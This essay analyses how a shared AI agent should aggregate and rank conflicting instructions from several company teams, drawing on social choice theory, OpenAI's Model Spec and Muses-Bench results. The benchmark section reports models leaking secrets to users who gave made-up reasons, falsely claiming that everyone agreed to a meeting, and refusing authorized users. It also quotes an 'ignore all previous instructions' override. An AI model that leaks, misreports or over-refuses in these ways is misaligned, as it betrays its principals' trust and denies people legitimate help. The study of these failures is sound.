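*W*(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*)

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up goals in this way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics.

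Harsanyi's first premise is that each person's ranking of uncertain prospects and the overall ranking are both consistent in the way expected utility theory requires. A person's scores then describe which gambles they would accept. For example, if sales is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst, that outcome scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second premise, *ex-ante Pareto*, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

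To see how a sum follows, suppose the company scores outcomes from 0, when sales and legal both get their worst, to 1, when both get their best. Its score is *w* when sales gets its best outcome and legal its worst, and *v* in the reverse case. Suppose also that one outcome is worth 0.7 to sales and 0.4 to legal, and there are two coin tosses to compare. In the joint toss, heads gives both teams this outcome and tails gives both their worst. In the split toss, heads gives sales an outcome worth 0.7 and legal its worst, while tails gives legal an outcome worth 0.4 and sales its worst.

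Each team has the same chances in both tosses, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good for the company. In the split toss, heads is worth 0.7*w* to the company, because legal gets its worst either way and sales would accept a 70% chance of its best instead. By the same reasoning, tails is worth 0.4*v*. In the joint toss, only heads is worth anything, so the outcome it gives must be worth 0.7*w* + 0.4*v*, a weighted sum.

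The argument assumes that any outcome for sales could occur together with any outcome for legal, which isn't true when one email affects both. Harsanyi's result holds without this assumption, but the weights may no longer be unique. Some philosophers also reject the consistency rules, and others accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not for gambles.

The Pareto principle also leaves out any interests a company has beyond those of its teams. Harsanyi wanted to exclude such interests for states and cultures, but a company that is the agent's principal does have them. If all five teams in the invented example would gain from keeping quiet about a security fault, the principle implies that silence is better, even though it would harm customers and shareholders. The company could add its own goals to the sum as a sixth term, but it would then have to choose someone to score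 them.

### Why the result depends on the scale

Suppose the agent can reply to a customer with or without mentioning an upcoming feature. Sales and legal each score both replies, and the company weights their scores equally.

| Reply | Sales | Legal | Total | Total if sales doubles its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the feature | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weight on each team's scores, the agent does not mention the feature at first, but it does after sales doubles its scores. Sales still has the same preferences and would accept the same gambles. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. "Equal weight" therefore means nothing until someone decides how a point for sales compares with a point for legal.

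The company could require each team's scores to add up to the same total. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) does this in one of its models, where each person's scores sum to 1. In the example, the two replies would then tie at 1. But suppose someone lists silence as two options, ignoring the customer's question and politely declining to answer it. If legal likes both equally, it has to give each 0.5, and mentioning the feature wins by 1 to 0.5 only because silence is listed twice.

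Scoring each team's worst reply 0 and its best reply 1 avoids that problem but creates another. If the list includes a disastrous reply that legal would score at −90, the gap between silence and mentioning the feature shrinks to a tenth of legal's scale, and the result favors sales only because the list included a reply that nobody wants.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare utilities between people. A company can partly avoid this problem by expressing many of its goals in money. If mentioning the feature would bring in $6,000 and create an expected $10,000 in legal claims, the finance department can compare the two. However, both estimates would come from teams with a stake in the answer, and treating engineers fairly in their reviews has no obvious dollar value.

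### Why teams exaggerate

In an *assistance game*, a machine acts for a person but has to infer the person's goals from their actions. With one person, accurate teaching benefits both sides. Fickinger and colleagues studied machines that serve several people and try to maximise their combined benefit. Each person still wants the best result for themselves, so teaching the machine accurately may no longer be in their interest.

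Suppose the example agent averages two teams' requests to set the share of replies that mention upcoming features. Sales wants 40% and legal wants none, so the share is 20% if both answer honestly. If sales asks for 80% instead, it gets the 40% it wanted. Legal can't offset this by lowering its own request, because it can't ask for less than zero.

Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people on a grid of 30 squares with three features. Each person demonstrated one route, and a machine inferred a single set of goals from both routes and planned its own. The first person valued two of the features. When the second person valued one of the same features, an honest route served the first person best. When the second person valued only the third feature, the researchers' program found a misleading route that served the first person better. Because this was a small simulation with computed strategies,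 it shows that an incentive to mislead exists, but not how often people would act on it.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe the strategy as exaggerating how much one likes or dislikes something. They compare it to what happened in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Pranksters sent Tay many extreme messages, and in less than a day its posts included racist comments.

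No formula removes the problem in general. The 2020 papers build on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and consider methods under which each person has one best strategy, whatever the others do. If people lose little by giving a demonstration and the method involves no chance, it must either let one person choose the outcome or allow only two outcomes. A yes-or-no vote is safe because people can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option, as they can with scores.

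*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training language models on people's judgements of their answers. With existing methods, one person who lies strategically about their judgements can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that removes the incentive to lie can do *k* times worse than the best possible result when *k* people give judgements.

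People have less reason to exaggerate when what they ask for also affects them directly. Fickinger and colleagues analysed a vote among three people over three options. When votes had no direct consequences for the voters, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly. The share fell to a ninth when each voter also received the option they voted for and cared about it as much as about the group's result. A company could try something similar by testing a team's instruction on that team's own work before extending it to others.

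The company could also charge each team for the harm its request does to the others, which economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. If sales inflates its 6 points to 12 and wins, it pays 10, the amount legal loses, for something worth 6, so it would have done better to tell the truth. This requires a budget the teams care about and a common unit for their losses, and a company with such a unit would already have solved much of the scaling problem.

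### Majorities can approve contradictory instructions

If teams would exaggerate their scores, they could vote on each question separately instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies voting by issue as one way to remove the incentive to misreport. But when the questions are connected, separate votes can produce inconsistent answers.

Suppose three teams have to decide whether the agent may release a record. All agree that it may do so only if the requester is entitled to the record and the data are harmless.

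| Team | Is the requester entitled? | Are the data harmless? | Release the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each team's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, because two of the three teams accept each condition for release and two reject release. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a case in which three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each of the claims that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable gets a majority, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

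List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike.

Standing instructions can become inconsistent in this way over several months. Suppose the three teams vote in January that resellers are entitled to ticket records, in March that ticket records are harmless, and in May that the agent shouldn't release ticket records to resellers. Each instruction passes by two votes to one. Together with the release rule that everybody accepted at the start, they require the agent both to release the records and to withhold them, even though no team has changed its mind or contradicted itself.

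The agent releases the record if the teams vote only on the two conditions and let the answer follow, but not if they vote only on release, so whoever chooses the procedure may choose the result. For records, the company has a reason to let the vote on release decide, since it can't take back what it has released.

Requiring larger majorities also prevents contradictions, but it leaves more questions undecided. List and Pettit report that with *k* connected questions, the majority must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*. For the three questions about the record, that means more than two-thirds, so all three teams would have to agree. They agree on none of the questions, so the agent would have to ask someone. Five teams would have to agree unanimously on each of the 39 instructions in Chakrabarti's median file.

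List and Pettit also consider giving one person the authority to resolve conflicts between the group's judgements, as company directors often can. The owner of a shared agent could have this role, but the teams' opinions would then be treated unequally.

### When the teams expect different things

Harsanyi's argument assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Sales and legal may disagree about those likelihoods as well as about what they want. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when they do, fixed weights can leave both sides worse off, by their own estimates, than weights that change with events.

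In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second arrangement, which works like a bet. No robot that maximises a sum of Alice's and Bob's values with fixed weights would follow it.

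The theorem covers *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning plans of action that nobody can improve for one principal without making things worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Under such a policy, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent then observed. For two principals, the new weight of the first is

*w*₁′ = *w*₁*p*₁ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂)

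where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two principals gave to the observation.

Suppose sales and legal start with equal weights. Sales thinks there is an 80% chance that a customer will renew a contract, and legal thinks 40%. If the customer renews, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so sales has two-thirds and legal one-third. If the customer doesn't renew, they become proportional to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so sales has one-quarter and legal three-quarters. Before the result is known, each team expects its own weight to average about 58%, up from 50%, so each can welcome the arrangement.

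After the shift, the agent trusts sales more on renewals and also gives more weight to what sales *wants*. By forecasting renewals well, sales could gain more influence over replies that create legal risks, even though the renewals don't show that legal was wrong about those risks. If the teams have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies again.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result and stresses its assumption that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Colleagues, however, often disagree because they know different things. Legal may remember a customer's claim that nobody in sales has heard of, and telling sales about it would be better than betting on the outcome.

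The theorem also concerns principals who have separate goals. If the organization is the only principal, the teams' forecasts are just evidence. The organization can rely on the sales team's forecasts because they have been accurate, without giving that team's goals more weight.

### Is an agreed shift still role drift?

If the teams and the company understood and approved the rule for changing the weights, the agent's actual role still matches its approved role when the weights change. The shift therefore isn't role drift as defined earlier.

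Still, the effect can be as large as that of drift. If the renewal example repeats with the same forecasts, two renewals in a row give sales 80% of the weight and five give it 97%. By then legal's goals hardly count, and the people who agreed to the rule may have left. The company could therefore keep every team's weight between, say, 20% and 80% and tell the owner whenever a weight reaches a limit. The teams would give up some of the expected gain from the bet, but they could describe the agent's role in advance.

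The losing team will also want to change the agreement afterwards. Once the cake looks red, Bob would rather have half of it than the nothing he agreed to. If managers restore equal weights whenever a team complains, the teams can't rely on the agreement and lose the benefit of making it.

A change like this would be drift if no one had agreed to it. For instance, an agent might save a note that advice from sales is usually good, then start favouring sales in unrelated disputes.

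### Limits before trade-offs

The company can also rule out some options before adding up the teams' scores. If legal's ban is a firm limit, the agent first discards every reply that mentions an unreleased feature, no matter how high sales scores that reply, and then chooses among the rest.

Suppose the agent has the third option of sending a link to the company's public announcements. Sales scores it at 3 and legal at 8, for a total of 11 against 10 for silence, so the agent sends the link. Legal could still get silence by doubling its scores, which would make the totals 20 for silence and 19 for the link. The limit restricts what a team can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't stop teams from doing so.

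If teams could set limits that the agent must never break, they would have a reason to present their ordinary wishes as limits. Too many limits might leave the agent with no permissible reply, and a limit applies even when breaking it would do much more good than harm. Each limit should therefore need approval from someone outside the team that wants it. The company also needs a rule for which limit takes precedence when two conflict.

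### Hidden votes in training and ratings

Recent research on social choice, the study of how groups reach decisions, has found similar problems in how developers train language models. People compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a scoring model on their choices, then trains the language model to score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this procedure a "hidden ballot box". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the standard method acts as a voting rule that ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

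The actual scoring model is less reliable, because the same set of parameters has to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple type of scoring model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the data look the same as if nobody cared.

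A company that pools staff ratings to choose between two versions of its agent's instructions is also holding an implicit vote. If 60 people in support and 4 in legal rate the replies, a version that everyone in legal rejects can win 94% of the votes. Counting each team separately would prevent this, but the company would still have to decide how much weight to give each team's result.

Halpern and colleagues discuss one alternative, *Nash welfare*, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. The table shows the results of both methods for the three replies.

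| Reply | Sales | Legal | Sum | Sum if sales triples its scores | Product | Product if sales triples its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the feature | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Links to public announcements | 3 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 24 | 72 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the sales scores changes the winner under addition but not under multiplication, where every product triples. But the products depend on what counts as zero. If sales insists that the link is worth nothing to it either, all three products are zero and multiplication can't pick a winner. Critch describes a similar weakness in bargaining, where a party can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal.

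Sometimes a group has no stable favourite. Three teams can rank three styles of reply so that each style loses to another by two votes to one. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which settle such cases by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Random choice might be fine for the tone of an email, but customers who ask the same question about a refund should get the same answer.

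### Discussion before instruction

The teams can also meet before they instruct the agent and give it one joint instruction, which makes them a collective principal. This can help even if they don't agree on everything. According to List and Pettit, majority votes are always consistent if an odd number of voters can be lined up, for example from cautious to permissive, so that on every question the "yes" votes are all at one end and the "no" votes at the other. The majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle.

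In the record example, B doubts that the data are harmless and C doubts that the requester is entitled, so no such line exists. If C persuaded B that the data were harmless, B would favour release and the majority's answers would be consistent. They would also be consistent if B persuaded C that the data weren't harmless, but the majority would then refuse. But List and Pettit note that discussion doesn't always bring people closer together. The other teams may also give in to a forceful team without being persuaded.

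AI systems may make such discussions easier. Halpern and colleagues mention programs that draft statements a divided group can accept, such as the Habermas machine. The owner could use a similar tool to draft a joint instruction for the teams to correct. Five teams can't discuss every request, though, so the owner would have to save meetings for serious conflicts.

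## Which instruction should win when teams conflict?

The agent has to decide what to write in today's emails even if the teams haven't settled a conflict. The best rule for a shared agent is to follow the team responsible for the subject, and to let a later instruction replace an earlier one only if both come from the same team. If several teams are responsible, or none is, and a mistake would be serious, the agent should ask a person. OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on conflicting instructions, but they rely on the latest instruction, which suits a conversation with one person better than an agent shared by five teams.

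### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Refuse to help make a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message it adds to the model's input | Apply extra rules for younger users |
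| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | Give maths students hints, not solutions |
| User | Whoever uses the application | Solve this problem for me |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override | Avoid swearing |

If a student tells the maths tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints. Web pages, quoted text and tool results have no authority unless an instruction with authority tells the model to follow them.

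To decide which instructions apply, the model first collects all those that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that look like a mistake, and any that a later message at the same level contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible.

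*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users can change OpenAI's defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only by an explicit instruction, which keeps the change visible. One user's instruction has no such protection from another user's.

The Spec also has rules for agents that act on their own. The agent and the user should agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and when it must stop for approval. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to the scope, even one that seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. OpenAI warns against very narrow scopes, because people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything.

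Within its scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer actions it can undo. Side effects include sending an email and expanding access to data. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, the agent could offer to archive them instead.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The rule on side effects moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added a section on how the model should use memories and past conversations to understand people's intentions. If a shared agent's memory holds notes from five teams, the model also has to work out whose intentions each note reflects.

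### What the Spec leaves open

The five teams in the invented example would probably all have the same level of authority. They are users if they type requests into a channel, and they may all count as developers if they build the agent's configuration together. Neither arrangement ranks legal above support, so only the rule about later messages can settle a conflict between them.

Even that rule may not apply, because it compares messages, and software often loads an agent's standing instructions as a single block of text. If the instructions from sales, legal and support are all in one message, none of them is in a later message. The model then has to use a more general provision and resolve the conflict by considering the higher-level authority and the overall purpose.

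The scope rule has a similar gap. Engineering deployed the agent to summarise bug tickets, so if engineering is the "original user", only engineering could approve replies to customers, even though it doesn't speak for the company on that subject. If each new team counts as a user with its own scope, the rule doesn't limit the agent's role as a whole. The time limit would help in both cases, because someone would have to confirm the work again.

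A company that builds its own agent on OpenAI's models could put legal's ban at developer level and the other teams' requests at user level. This would protect the ban, but the company would have only two levels for five teams. Developer-level instructions also outrank user-level ones on every subject, so if legal added a developer-level word limit for bug summaries, engineering couldn't override it.

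Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that companies have little independent guidance for writing such documents. Mowshowitz criticises many of OpenAI's new examples for teaching little about difficult cases, because each has several reasons that support the same answer.

### Six rules applied to two emails

Suppose that in month 4 sales told the agent to mention upcoming features, in month 7 legal banned any statement about unreleased features, and in month 10 support demanded full answers. In month 11, one customer asks when a planned reporting feature will come out. Another asks how to export invoices, and the agent has read that a better export tool is on the way. If the agent takes all three instructions literally, the possible rules for choosing between them give these results.

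| Rule | Question about the release date | Question about exporting invoices | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest instruction wins | Gives the date | Mentions the new tool | A team cancels a limit it has never seen |
| Highest rank wins | Depends on who wrote each instruction | Depends on who wrote each instruction | A senior person overrules the team that answers for the risk |
| Responsible team wins | Withholds the date | Doesn't mention the new tool | Several teams are responsible, or none is |
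| More specific instruction wins | Withholds the date | May mention the new tool | A team writes itself a narrow exception |
| Most cautious instruction wins | Withholds the date | Doesn't mention the new tool | Silence does harm |
| Stop and ask | Waits for an answer | Waits for an answer | There are too many questions, or the wrong person answers |

When one person gives two conflicting instructions, the later one is good evidence that they have changed their mind, but support's demand for full answers is no evidence that legal has changed its mind. The support manager was thinking about customers who had complained, and may never have read legal's ban. Taken literally, though, a full answer includes the release date and the new export tool. Under "latest wins", support would therefore accidentally reverse the company's policy on unreleased features, and legal wouldn't find out.

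People can forget even their own rules. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the field's most useful material then began to appear as preprints and company papers, which the tool left out for months without showing an error. A team is even less likely to remember another team's rule. Under "latest wins," sales could also restore its instruction at any time by sending it again.

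If the higher-ranked person's instruction wins, the result depends on who typed each one. When a vice-president writes the sales instruction to mention upcoming features and a junior lawyer writes the ban on mentioning them, the agent mentions them. If the company's top lawyer had typed the same ban, it might have won, although the legal risk is identical. Department heads would soon have to write all their teams' instructions themselves.

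Letting the responsible team decide produces sensible replies to both customers, because legal speaks for the company on unreleased features. But a third customer might be losing data because of a fault and ask whether a fix is coming. Legal's ban covers the fix because it is unreleased, but support is responsible for helping the customer, so following either team alone could be a mistake.

Courts often treat a specific law as an exception to a general one. By the same reasoning, legal's ban is an exception to support's demand, which covers every question. This reasoning works less well against sales, whose instruction about replies to customers is arguably narrower than a ban on any statement at all. Sales could make it narrower still by naming one feature and one group of customers. But in law, the same legislature has usually made both the general rule and the exception, whereas sales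 has no authority to make exceptions to legal's ban.

Letting the more cautious instruction win also gives sensible replies to the first two customers. Under OpenAI's version of this rule, the model should do nothing when two root-level principles conflict. That is workable because there are few such principles. In a company, any team could block another's work by adding a ban, and old bans would pile up because people rarely notice what is missing, as with Illingworth's research tool. The cautious choice may also be unclear. Saying nothing to the customer who is losing data reduces the company's legal risk, but a warning protects the customer.

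### Conflicts that a narrower reading removes

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Customers had complained about partial answers, so support probably wanted the agent to address every question, not to disclose everything it knew. The agent could address the customer's question and still respect the ban by writing, "We don't discuss future features, but here is how to build that report today."

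One way to tell a real conflict from an apparent one is to ask whether the person who wrote each instruction would agree, on seeing the reply, that the agent had followed it. The support manager would probably accept the reply about the report, so support's conflict with legal is only apparent. Sales and legal have a real conflict, because the sales manager wouldn't accept a reply that left out the new export tool, and any reply that mentioned it would break legal's ban.

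OpenAI's new Spec encourages this kind of reading. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should understand what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. But an agent that looks for the purpose behind an instruction can also interpret it too freely. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

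A company can reduce this risk by letting the agent interpret teams' demands narrowly, but not their limits. Legal's ban on statements about a feature would mean very little if the agent decided that a release date didn't count as one. The agent also shouldn't have another agent send the date, since under the new Spec, models shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating. Limits need the stricter reading because mistakes about them are harder to fix. If the agent reads support's demand too narrowly, someone can send the missing information the next day, but if it promises a customer a release date, the company can't make the customer forget it.

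### When to stop and ask

Under OpenAI's Spec, a model should lean towards asking before a potentially costly action if an instruction seems out of line with the user's intent, may contain a mistake or has an unclear origin. OpenAI lists contradictory information as one sign of a mistake. That makes sense for a single user, but when five teams contradict one another, each may have meant what it wrote.

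As a rough guide, asking is worthwhile if

*pL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent would otherwise choose wrongly, *L* is the cost of a wrong choice, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a question costs $5 of somebody's time. If the agent has a 10% chance of wrongly promising a feature, and such a promise costs $2,000 on average, asking avoids an expected loss of $200. If it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong format for a report, and fixing the format costs $1, the expected loss is only 50 cents. The agent should then pick a format and carry on. The calculation assumes that the person gives the right answer. Someone who approves everything adds the cost of asking without reducing the risk.

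The agent can ask fewer questions by asking about the instructions instead of each email. Suppose it handles 200 emails a day and 5% of them touch on unreleased features. It would have to ask ten questions a day if it asked about each of those emails, but only one in total if it asked about the instructions and saved the answer.

The easiest time to ask about a conflict is when a team adds an instruction. In month 10, the agent could have replied that legal restricts statements about unreleased features and asked whether support wanted an exception. The support manager would still have remembered the reason for the new rule and could have discussed the conflict with legal. Asking at that point would miss conflicts that arise only in unusual cases, such as the customer who is losing data. The question could also reveal a secret, for example if legal had banned any mention of a planned merger.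 In that case, the agent could name the team to contact without describing the ban.

The agent should ask the team responsible for the subject which instruction to follow. A support worker in the thread may want to close a ticket but have no authority to lift the ban it concerns. If two teams are responsible, their shared manager or the agent's owner should answer. Each of these people needs a deputy for holidays and sick leave.

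The agent can do the undisputed part of the work while it waits. For example, it can answer a customer's other questions and say that a colleague will follow up on the rest. A scheduled overnight job can skip the disputed step and record that it did so. Existing limits should stay in force. If nobody answers within a working day, the question should go to the deputy, and silence shouldn't count as approval.

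Waiting can also do lasting harm. The customer who is losing data needs a warning tonight, so legal could approve a standard warning in advance for the agent to send in such cases.

### An order for applying the rules

A company could have its agent work through the rules in this order:

1. Discard any instruction that breaks the law, the model developer's rules or the agent's charter.
2. Look for an action that satisfies all the remaining instructions, reading demands narrowly if necessary, but not limits.
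3. If there is none, follow the team responsible for the subject.
4. If that team has contradicted itself, follow its later instruction, unless the earlier one is a specific limit that the later one doesn't mention.
5. If several teams are responsible, or none is, take the course that is easiest to undo, and ask a person if a mistake would be costly.

A narrower reading of the instructions resolves the conflict between support and legal. In the conflict between sales and legal, legal's instruction wins because the subject is legal's responsibility. The email about lost data has to be settled at the last step, because legal and support both have a claim to decide.

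The exception for specific limits keeps teams from accidentally lifting their own restrictions. If support had banned refund offers by email in month 3, its demand for full answers in month 10 shouldn't lift that ban. Support would have to withdraw the ban explicitly, much as OpenAI's users must explicitly change the default on truthfulness.

The agent should also tell a team when it isn't following that team's instruction. Under the Spec, a model should usually just ignore instructions that don't apply. This does little harm if a user has replaced their own request, but sales could believe for months that the agent was promoting new features when it wasn't. A message would let sales raise the matter with legal.

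In OpenAI's message format, the application labels each message with its source, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A company's software could similarly label every standing instruction with its team, subject and date. The model would still have to apply the order of priority correctly, and OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 Thinking's overall compliance with the company's Model Spec at 87%.

The best objection to this order is that it leaves too much to the agent's judgement. The agent has to decide what the subject is before it can follow the responsible team. If a customer asks for a discount because a feature is late, the subject could be prices, which belong to sales, complaints, which belong to support, or statements about the feature, which belong to legal. The agent's choice decides which team's instruction wins, perhaps without anyone noticing. With "latest wins", the agent only has to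 compare dates, and anyone can check the result.

The agent could split such an email by subject, letting sales decide on the discount and letting legal decide what to write about the feature. But people would have more questions to answer, and somebody would have to keep the list of subjects up to date. The teams may neglect that job for the same reason they neglect reviews.

The objection is decisive for a company that won't maintain such a list, and that company would do better with a simpler rule, under which the latest instruction wins but a limit stays in force until the team that set it removes it. The customers who asked about the release date and about exporting invoices would get the same treatment as under the longer order. However, any team could then set limits on any subject, including another team's work, so the owner would have to approve new limits and regularly check whether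 the old ones are still needed.

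## How well do current models serve several people at once?

A rule for settling conflicts only helps if the model behind the agent can apply it. In tests, the best recent models usually choose the right requests when people disagree and someone has told them who outranks whom. They are worse at protecting information without also refusing people who are entitled to it, and at keeping track of what each person in a group has said. Models that do well with two levels of authority failed most tasks that had up to twelve. None of these tests covers instructions that several teams add over many months.

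### What Muses-Bench measures

Muses-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, uses the weighted sum of goals described earlier, but the agent may choose only actions that a stated policy permits. The policy determines whose request wins a conflict and who may see which information. Muses-Bench fixes the priorities and the policy in every test, so a model never has to work out how much each person's goals should count.

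In the first of three scenarios, requests from 2 to 10 users arrive together. One version asks the model to list the requests it accepts and refuses. Its score is

*F*₁ = 2*c* / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the number of requests the model accepted, *r* is the number it should have accepted, and *c* is the number in both groups. A model that accepts five requests, three of them correctly, when it should have accepted four scores 6/9, or 67%. Another version asks the model to do the work, and a program checks requirements such as a word limit.

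In the second scenario, the model guards a confidential resource for up to ten rounds of conversation. Some simulated users falsely claim to have permission, press for an answer or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who get nothing confidential, and the usefulness score is the share of authorized users who get what they asked for.

In the third, the model arranges a meeting. In half of the 216 cases, users mention some of their constraints only when asked. The model succeeds if the final time suits everyone who has to attend.

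### Results for recent models

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the newer ones.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
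| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |

Newer models have come out since, and the best may now do better, though newer models weren't always better at choosing which requests to accept. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have.

Most models met fewer requirements when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 94.2 with compatible requests to 86.8 with conflicting ones, GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 92.4 to 82.0.

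Privacy scores tended to fall as conversations went on, with Claude Sonnet 5 dropping from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. An average score can also hide how many conversations go wrong. In a closer analysis, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8 but disclosed something to an unauthorized user in 36% of conversations. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for a protected record, then gave the same user a secret session ID in response to a made-up reason, while still maintaining that direct access to the vault was prohibited.

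GPT-5.6-Sol almost never disclosed anything, but it failed to serve about 40% of authorized users. In the invented company, an agent like this might withhold ticket figures from unauthorized engineers but also from the personnel staff who should see them.

GLM-5.3 arranged 85% of meetings when everyone stated their availability at the start, but 75% when it had to collect that information itself. In a typical failure, an employee named Rupert said that system maintenance ruled out Wednesday at 10:30, and Llama 3 70B, an older model, then wrote that everybody had agreed on that time.

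### Are several people harder to serve than one?

Yang and colleagues reran some cases with a single user, using four older models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B. The effect was clearest for scheduling, where success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when one organizer answered for everybody from the same calendars. With full information, GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94%. The calendars were no easier to reconcile, so most of the difficulty must come from following several speakers.

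All four models also served authorized users better when nobody else was in the conversation. GPT-5.2's usefulness score rose from 60 to nearly 100, so it evidently released the confidential text to authorized users who asked alone. In shared conversations, it refused legitimate requests because other people were also asking.

The presence of legitimate users alongside an attacker affected privacy differently across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected information better when the attacker was the only user, scoring 90 instead of 78. GPT-5.2 disclosed secrets in 32% of conversations with a lone attacker and in none when legitimate users were present. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' requests reminded the model of the policy. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that is safe in private messages will be safe in a shared channel, or the reverse.

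The single-user tests cast some doubt on whether conflict causes the lower scores on conflicting requests. GPT-5.2 scored 88 on compatible requests and 77 on conflicting ones, but it scored about 78 even when it received only the highest-ranking user's request from each conflicting case. Those requests may simply have been harder to carry out. Qwen3-30B improved from 60 to 71 when the other users' requests were removed, so conflict probably did hurt its performance. Nobody has run this control on GPT-5.6-Sol, so it's unclear how much of its drop from 94.2 to 86.8 comes from conflict.

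In one test, the researchers gave the most authority to the most junior person and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task. Job titles made little difference to three of the four models, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did measurably worse, by 6.7 points. This is encouraging for a company that wants its agent to follow a junior lawyer over a vice-president on legal matters.

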